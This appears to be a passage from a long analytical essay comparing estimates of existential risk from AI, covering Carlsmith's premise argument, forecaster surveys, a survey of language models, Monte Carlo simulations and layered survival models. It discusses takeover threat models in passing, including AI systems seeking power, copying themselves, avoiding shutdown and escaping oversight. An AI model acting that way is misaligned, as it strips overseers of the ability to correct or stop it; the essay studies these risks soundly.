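The Incentives premise looks easier to support. Companies already build AI agents and sell them. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) recounts that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models in June 2026. But Anthropic had already built all three models, so the incentive to build them was clearly strong enough. These cases bear more on whether anyone would stop a dangerous system later.

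If a reader sets both premises to 100%, Carlsmith's original result rises to the 9.9% calculated earlier, and the nine products range from 1.7% to 63%. The highest is then 37 times the lowest, down from 107 times, so most of the disagreement remains even if everyone agrees that the systems exist and that people want to use them. Wallace is not among the nine, but his estimate changes the most, from 2% to as much as 21%, depending on the credence he would give the last premise.

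These figures keep the later credences fixed, which may be a mistake. Wallace suspected that people would need to understand AI systems' goals to build APS systems at all. If people have built them without that understanding, his 30% for alignment difficulty looks too low. Early arrival also leaves less time for safety research than arrival in 2060 would. LEAP's experts seem to agree that speed matters. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will lead to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is rapid, the median was 10%. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

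However, if the timelines premise is already true, it is true on the lenient reading, which only requires a system to beat the best humans at some important tasks. Such a system is much less likely to disempower humanity than one that beats the best humans at everything. Someone who assigns the timelines premise 100% on this reading should not then use credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment that they formed with a stronger system in mind.

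### Superforecasters on the same six premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters in 2022 and 2023 to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. They first answered alone, then discussed their answers as a team, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's estimates for the first three premises, at 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. Their medians were far lower than his for the other three, at 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe.

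The superforecasters' estimates for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their estimates for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%, and the disempowerment premise alone accounts for a factor of eight in that difference. The superforecasters were therefore more inclined than Carlsmith to think that people will want to build these systems and struggle to make them safe, but they doubted that this would end in disaster.

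Their median overall probability was 1%, although their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. This gap can arise even if every individual is consistent, because the person with the median answer on one premise is usually not the person with the median answer on the next. Among the nine reviewers, the product of the medians is instead the higher figure, at about 10%, while the median product is 5.1%. A group's overall estimate is therefore ambiguous unless it is identified as either the median of individual overall probabilities or the product of the premise medians.

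Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because the written arguments had not changed his view much and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions so far ahead. He also regarded the catastrophe premise as largely a matter of ethics, where a forecasting record carries less authority. That view is reasonable, but disagreement over this premise explains only a small part of the difference between his estimate and theirs. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for the premise with his 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

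Superforecasters' records help somewhat in deciding how much to trust them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One participant later objected that their subgroup had barely argued.

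By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk.

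The poor forecasts on benchmarks are a reason to distrust superforecasters who expect AI to progress slowly. They are a weaker reason to distrust the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions, because that group was already more confident than he was about timelines. Its optimism is about whether large failures will happen and how far the damage would spread, and none of the resolved questions tested either.

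### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project to find out why the disagreement persists. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

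They forecast a narrower event than Carlsmith's. The definition of an existential catastrophe by 2100 required human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or annual economic output below $1 trillion. A world where people live comfortably under AI rule would not count.

The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

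Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement well. Timelines do not explain much of it either. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups differed on how soon AI would be far beyond humans in every domain, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last three correspond roughly to the premises from alignment difficulty to disempowerment, on which the reviewers and superforecasters also disagree.

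The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the skeptics, who were not persuaded by theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, while a negative finding would reassure the concerned. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The evidence due by 2030 will probably not resolve most of this dispute.

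The groups' forecasts were closer over the next thousand years, for a wider set of bad outcomes that included a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being caused by AI. The concerned group's median probability was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Much of the large difference between their forecasts for 2100 is therefore about pace, though the deadline makes it look like a disagreement about whether the catastrophe will happen at all.

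The study found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Such a skeptic might accept fairly high credences for every premise and still reject their product, because in their experience long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. Varying the six credences would not capture that objection. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested a less psychological explanation, that people who predict a break with history need many steps to explain why it will happen, whereas their opponents can point to the historical record. Both explanations could be true, and the study was too small to distinguish between them.

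### Familiarity, worldview and kinds of premise

Another explanation for the disagreement is that skeptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. "P(doom)" is someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. The survey asked how familiar the experts were with ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements, several of which resemble Carlsmith's premises. On timelines, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On power-seeking, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, while 37% thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. On correcting failures, 35% agreed that we can always just turn misbehaving systems off.

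The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it could be switched off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect self-preservation and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, credences in different premises are also positively correlated.

The tool cluster was less familiar with safety research. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

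The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of those Field invited took part. When Field gave respondents short texts on AI risk, their views shifted slightly if at all. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers dismiss the problem, but not why people who have studied it remain skeptical.

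Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models did the classifying, although human reviewers checked part of the extraction. Still, the result agrees with the adversarial collaboration. Both sides think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about how AI systems will behave and whether people can recover from mistakes.

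The catastrophe premise makes values matter more to Carlsmith's argument than this suggests. Aschenbrenner gave that premise a probability of 50%, and the superforecasters gave it 40%. Aschenbrenner thought that systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and perhaps better.

### How much the answer depends on who is asked

Most surveys collect only one overall probability, so they don't provide estimates for the separate premises. They show how strongly that probability depends on who responds and how the question is worded.

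| Respondents | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | All six of Carlsmith's premises true by 2070 | 1% (median) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress), medians |
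| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Much the same event as the AI researchers | 50.5% (mean) |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the difference between the audience and the researchers partly to the audience having chosen to attend. The audience also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered after two more years of AI progress. The summit's organizers had invited leaders in the field of existential risk, most of whom had already concluded that the danger was serious. The superforecasters, whom skeptics would call the neutral group, have no record on this kind of question either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario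 Analysis* (2026) says the same of experts, and adds that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. Experts' views can also shift quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

Forecasts remain uncertain even with large panels of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert expressed. The two sources each accounted for about half. So even if there were a way to choose the right expert, that expert's forecast would still leave a wide range.

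Panels agree more on smaller disasters. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. These forecasts are only slightly relevant to Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures, because his dollar threshold is about ten times higher and he counts only damage done by AI systems seeking power. If an error in AI software running a power grid caused enough damage to meet LEAP's threshold, it would count for LEAP but not for Carlsmith.

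Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report higher probabilities over a much shorter period. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments took no new measures. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types.

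"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A costly cyberattack could qualify, so an estimate of 21.5% does not mean a 21.5% chance of human disempowerment. The categories also overlap, and an AI-designed bioweapon could count under several of them. Treating the 18 risks as independent, with a 10% chance for each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which the experts may not believe. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the averages are sensitive to a minority of experts with very high estimates.

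### What 241 language models answer

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had been asked. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, a main cause and a short explanation, and Kauk repeated every query five times. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88% of the models' answers.

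The models are not independent, so their agreement does not amount to 241 forecasters reaching a consensus that humans have failed to reach. They learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and their developers trained them further in similar ways. The models referred to experts, surveys or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by that later training.

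Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of extra judgments. If n judgments are equally reliable and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgments. For 241 models, that is about two independent judgments if the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than ten even if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it can't be inferred from the narrow spread, because models that all shared the same mistake would also agree closely.

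Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple averaging. First, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models might be better at identifying danger, or they might only have learned more from what worried people write. Second, longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses but widened their intervals, mostly upward. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates were closer to one another. Withholding published estimates from a model's training data, as Kauk suggests, would better test whether it can form an estimate independently. Asking for the six premises separately would also help, since a single figure of 10% doesn't show which premises the models rate as unlikely.

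## What simulation over premise ranges shows

Carlsmith's 5% uses one number for each premise. Monte Carlo simulation lets all six numbers vary at once. The analyst gives each premise a distribution, which is a range of possible values with a weight on each part of the range. A computer then does the following:

1. It draws one value for each premise at random, according to the weights.
2. It multiplies the six values and records the product.
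3. It repeats this several thousand times.
4. It sorts the products, so that the analyst can read off the mean, the median and the spread.

Suppose someone centers each range on Carlsmith's credence and treats every value in the range as equally likely. The ranges are 45–85% for timelines and for high-impact failures, 65–95% for incentives, 20–60% for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, and 90–100% for catastrophe. The product is 0.5% with all six premises at the bottom of their ranges and 25% with all six at the top. But if the values are drawn independently, the middle 90% of the products run only from about 2% to 10%, because six draws rarely all land near the same end. The chance that all six fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in a million.

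Carlsmith saw the same effect when he sampled from distributions. His range of 1% to 40% narrowed a bit, though he warned that the sampling missed some correlations between the premises.

### Froolow's 1.6%

The best-known simulation of this argument is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), by a writer with a background in health economics who posts as Froolow. It was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if people build AGI, and said a figure such as 3% would greatly change its priorities.

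Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The contest question was about the risk once AGI exists, so the survey left out timelines and set no deadline. Froolow also added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, to separate loss of control from misuse.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
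|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power-seeking disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
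| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The sampling method came from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when common estimates imply that there should be many. Froolow built each simulated estimate by picking one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplying the six. After 5,000 rounds, just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Froolow applied it to odds and converted the result back to a probability.)

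Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The reasoning is that one very low draw makes the whole product low, and no other draw can make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. As a check, Froolow moved Carlsmith's credences by at most 1% and ran the simulation again. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's, so the method doesn't produce low numbers when there is little uncertainty.

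### The mean and the geometric mean

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from two changes in the averaging method. Taking uncertainty into account does not by itself lower the mean, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however wide the distributions are. At a commenter's request, Froolow multiplied the simple averages of the survey answers and got 9.7%, almost the same as the simulation's mean of 9.65%. The 18.7% was higher because Froolow had averaged the answers to each question by their odds, which gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%, and many were near 100%. The rest of the drop, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from reporting the geometric mean of the simulated products instead of the ordinary mean.

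When we are unsure how large the risk of catastrophe is, we should act on the mean of the possible values rather than the geometric mean. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world where the risk is 0.1% and one where it is 20%. The mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.4%. In 1,000 worlds of each kind, we should expect one catastrophe among the safer worlds and 200 among the others, which is 201 in 2,000, or about 10%. If the risk were 1.4%, we should expect only about 28.

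The same reasoning rules out 1.6% as the overall probability in Froolow's simulation. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. Froolow's claim that the risk is probably below 3% is about the median, and it is compatible with a mean of almost 10%.

Anyone who has to choose before learning which world she is in should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a measure that prevents it costs 5. In the two-world example, doing nothing has an expected cost of about 10, so the measure is worth buying. Someone who used the geometric mean would put the expected cost at 1.4 and wrongly reject the measure.

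The spread matters if she can investigate first. She can then skip the measure in the safer world, accepting an expected loss of 0.1, and take it in the other, at a cost of 5. This lowers her average cost from 5 to 2.55, so the investigation is worth up to about 2.5 units. If both worlds had a 10% risk, the mean would be the same, but the investigation would be worth nothing.

Froolow illustrated this with a house that may have faulty wiring. If houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year and all others have a 1% chance, the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Froolow therefore urged funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That seems right, provided that they can find out in time. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected the best evidence available by 2030 to narrow their disagreement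 only slightly, which makes waiting for it less attractive.

Some commenters defended the geometric mean for a different use, combining several people's forecasts of the same event, where it has a good record. One of them suggested pooling the experts' answers to each premise by geometric mean, simulating the remaining uncertainty, and acting on the ordinary mean of the results. Froolow conceded there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean for the survey, and said the distribution had always been the main point.

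The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. Dropping the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, as another commenter suggested, raised the figure to about 7%. Froolow called this an important limitation.

The simulated products may also not describe possible worlds at all. One critic compared a respondent who thinks our survival depends on a fair coin flip with another who thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with equal probability. Both would write 50%, though only the second believes there are two kinds of world. The spread of the survey answers measures disagreement among 42 people. We can treat it as a distribution over worlds only if we assume that each answer is equally likely to be correct.

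### Premises that rise and fall together

Froolow's simulation can combine a pessimist's answer about alignment with an optimist's answer about disempowerment, even if no respondent holds both views. A commenter illustrated how much this can matter with two equally credible people, one who gives 10% to each of six premises and one who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, so the average is 47%. If the simulation draws each premise separately from one of the two, the average falls to 2.6%, because it rarely picks the second person for all six premises.

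Drawing the premises separately removes any correlation between them. If they are positively correlated, the simulation produces too few very low and very high results. The missing high results affect the mean more, so the mean is also too low.

The ranges from the start of this section show how large the effect can be. In the right-hand column below, each draw places all six premises at the same point in their ranges. This is the strongest possible positive dependence, so the true result probably lies between the two columns.

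| | Premises drawn separately | All six move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Mean | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| Middle 90% of products | 1.9–10% | 0.6–22% |
| Products above 10% | 6% | 31% |

Real answers show the same effect. The credences of Carlsmith's nine reviewers are positively correlated, and the product of each reviewer's credences averages 11.8%. Shuffling the answers among the reviewers lowers that average to 7.5%. Two of the nine reviewers have products of 30% or more, compared with only about 1.4% of the shuffled combinations.

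Froolow replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly concerned alignment. But when Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 9.7% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow thought an error of roughly 50% was tolerable when the uncertainty covered orders of magnitude. That may be fair for the geometric mean, but for a funder using the mean, the change moves the estimate from well below the Future Fund's 15% to slightly above it.

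Other critics objected to the fixed list of premises, since a model with several separate routes to disaster would probably give a higher estimate. Froolow agreed that the essay dealt only with uncertainty about the numbers. In response, Froolow left the structure for a second essay and narrowed some of the claims to catastrophes from out-of-control AI, but also thought that a different structure might lower the estimate for this risk, for instance if it assigned a higher probability to deliberate misuse.

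Froolow had already tried a version with four premises instead of six. It produced fewer extremely low results, but the geometric mean barely changed. This is some evidence that the number of steps wasn't the main cause of the result. It doesn't address the critics' objection, because the shorter version is still a single chain of premises.

### Which premise the spread comes from

Simulation can also show which premise is responsible for most of the uncertainty. The usual tool is variance-based sensitivity analysis. For each premise it asks how much of the variance in the final product would disappear, on average, if someone learned that premise's correct value. Writing P for the product and pᵢ for the value of premise i, this share is

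Sᵢ = Var(E[P | pᵢ]) / Var(P)

To estimate it, the analyst fixes one premise at a value, averages the product over draws of the other five, repeats this for many values, and measures how much the averages vary. When the premises are independent there is a shortcut. If cᵢ is the standard deviation of premise i divided by its mean, then

Sᵢ = cᵢ² / [(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)…(1 + c₆²) − 1]

With the ranges used above, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 31% of the variance, timelines and high-impact failures for 12% each, incentives for 4%, and catastrophe for less than 1%. The remaining 8% or so comes from interactions, because a change in one premise's probability has a larger effect when the others are high.

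Changing one input at a time misses those interactions. Raising alignment difficulty from 20% to 60% adds about 5 percentage points to the result if the other premises have Carlsmith's values. It adds 16 points if they are all at the top of their ranges, and only 1 if they are all at the bottom. A test that starts from a single set of values gives one of these figures, while the variance-based method averages over all of them.

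The shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose, so a premise can look unimportant just because she was overconfident about it. They are also hard to interpret when premises are correlated, since learning about one reveals something about the others.

Froolow instead compared the draws behind simulated risks below 3% with those behind risks above 35%. Among the questions about loss of control, the one about disempowerment separated the two groups best. It was also the one on which experts and other respondents disagreed most, with an estimate of 76% from experts and 57% from all respondents together. Froolow therefore recommended more research on whether people could contain an AI system that had already gained some power.

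### Simulations of AI misuse

Such simulations are still unusual in work on AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that analysts of catastrophic risk mostly express uncertainty through narrative or multiple scenarios and have few methods for assigning probabilities to those scenarios. The most detailed recent simulations concern cyberattacks, for which there is at least some data on past damage.

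*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every necessary step, and the damage from a success. For one type, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor at several levels of AI capability. For the other eight types, the team used language models in place of experts. When the team tested the language models on the ransomware model too, they tended to predict smaller increases in risk than the experts did, and their results were less spread out.

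In each round, the simulation picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. If the expert is pessimistic about several factors, the round uses pessimistic distributions for all of them. This avoids the main flaw in Froolow's sampling.

The choice of average also matters in the ransomware results. The mean risk from the human experts' estimates was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very costly draws pulled it up. Someone who planned around the median would have prepared for much less than the expected damage. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, using an index that measures how much the whole distribution of risk, not just its variance, changes when one factor is known. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

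Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their model in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* still leaves out some dependence. For example, more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. They also set the chance of success by unlisted routes to zero for simplicity, and they expect their method to understate the risk where rare disasters cause much of the harm.

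One way to add missing dependence between steps is to include a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects several of them. Another is to use a copula, a function that makes variables move together without changing their individual distributions. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) combines copulas with Monte Carlo simulation. Because data on AI's effects are lacking, it borrows distributions from "lookalikes", phenomena that resemble AI. A good lookalike would be much harder to find for the disempowerment of humanity than for a cyberattack.

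### The precision hidden in a distribution

A simulation over a range of 20–60% for alignment difficulty requires a probability for each part of the range. Treating all values as equally likely is itself an assumption, which implies exactly a 50% chance that the correct figure is above 40%. Treating equal ratios as equally likely is just as reasonable, and gives 20–30% the same weight as 40–60%. Switching to this second weighting for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment lowers the mean risk from 5.1% to 4.3% without any new evidence.

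The effect on the extremes is much larger. When every value in a range is equally likely and the premises are drawn independently, about 6% of the products are above 10%. If the probability peaks in the middle of each range and falls steadily to zero at the ends, the share drops to about 2%. If every value is equally likely but all six premises move together, the share is 31%. The ranges are the same in all three cases, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes that would show which case is right.

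More draws make the result more precise for the chosen distributions, but they can't show whether those distributions were right. A person with an imprecise credence doesn't assign weights to the values in her range, so whoever runs a simulation that needs weights has to make up part of her opinion.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this false precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* by asking assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. Murray and colleagues note that other methods can work with intervals directly, though the calculations can be demanding. Water and climate planners use exploratory modeling, which also doesn't need the weights. They run a model over many combinations of values and look for the ones that would make a plan fail.

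## What happens when the argument is cut differently

An analyst can set alignment difficulty to 20% or 60%, but every run of the simulation still multiplies the probabilities of the same list of premises. That list is also an assumption. Catastrophe might take more or fewer steps, there might be several paths to it, or survival might be the outcome that requires a long run of successes.

### Four layers that must all fail

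Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start by asking how humanity could survive AI. The three philosophers describe four ways, which they call survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, so nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** a worldwide ban on the necessary research keeps such systems from being built.
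- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. With T, C, A and O for the four layers in order, the probability is

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T, C fail) × P(O fails | T, C, A fail)

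"Destruction" means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The period considered is the next few thousand years. Five invented characters illustrate how the total depends on the inputs.

| Chance that the layer holds, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
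|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, but their survival probabilities, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. A sixth character, the "hesitant pessimist," gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success. The paper gives the resulting risk as roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

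Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable because every layer faces a serious challenge. AI systems may help improve AI systems, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would require worldwide agreement, even though each country gains by continuing to develop AI. Competition for resources and people's attempts to control AI give powerful systems reasons for conflict with us. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

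The argument's conclusion is that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus prevents catastrophe must still give alignment and oversight at least a 75% chance between them to bring the risk down to 5%. A 50% chance for alignment, and 50% for oversight if alignment fails, is enough. With four equally reliable layers, a success rate of about 53% each brings the risk below 5%, and 69% each brings it below 1%. The argument works better against people who regard the risk as negligible than against those who put it at 3% or 4%.

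The long time frame also makes a large difference. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, humanity has a 95% chance of getting through 50 years but only a 14% chance of getting through 2,000. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070, by contrast, lowers his estimate. If the technology were certain to arrive by then, his 5.1% would become 7.9%.

### Who has to explain what

Denying a premise is enough to turn it into a survival story, and Carlsmith himself restated his argument in terms of survival. Starting from survival changes what each side has to explain. When someone describes how AI could destroy humanity, a skeptic can answer that the story is speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want the skeptic to explain how humanity will survive, and they argue that this explanation may be just as speculative.

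In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) concludes more modestly that neither side may assume its own view is true until someone refutes it. That seems right, because the order in which people ask the questions is not evidence about AI and so can't make either destruction or survival the default.

The starting point also determines how the argument counts futures that nobody thought of. Carlsmith's product counts unlisted routes to catastrophe as survival, while the four-layer product counts unlisted routes to survival as destruction.

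### Layers that depend on one another

In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi disputes that the moderate optimist's 50% for each layer is a natural choice for someone with no information. He points out that people would probably use AI to oversee very powerful AI, which only works if the overseeing AI is aligned. This kind of oversight would therefore fail if alignment had failed.

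Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. Someone who is indifferent between the two kinds should take away half of oversight's 50% once alignment has failed. Oversight then has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing, so the risk is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

That is a 50% increase on 6.25%, although Grossi gives it as roughly 33%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a successful ban on research. A ban is a crude way of controlling dangerous systems, and it is no longer available once the cultural plateau has failed. This leaves only a third of the original 50% and raises the risk to 10.4%.

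These figures are less certain than the general point they illustrate. Grossi also assumes that successful alignment guarantees the kind of oversight that relies on aligned AI. If alignment has a 50% chance, that kind of oversight already has a 50% chance. A person who gives 50% to oversight of every kind therefore leaves no chance that other methods would work when alignment fails. The risk would be 12.5%, as if there were only three layers. Grossi acknowledges that the principle he relies on, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing favors one option over another, is controversial. A reader who has directly estimated how well oversight would work if alignment failed has no reason to change her estimate.

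The dependence between the layers is real, however. Cappelen and colleagues introduce the challenges to the four layers as structurally independent, but they later grant that some challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Extreme reliability is hard to achieve in both, and an AI system in conflict with humanity would be less aligned and harder to oversee.

A failed attempt at one layer may also weaken the next. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban and funding for AI research dries up, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Oversight methods would then be out of date, and the system might regard humanity as a threat because people had tried to prevent its existence. He compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks the reaction to accidents may have delayed safer reactors. The formula uses the same number for a failed cultural plateau whether nobody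 attempted a ban or a ban collapsed, so it can't represent a policy that backfires unless the analyst separates those cases.

### Survival stories that nobody listed

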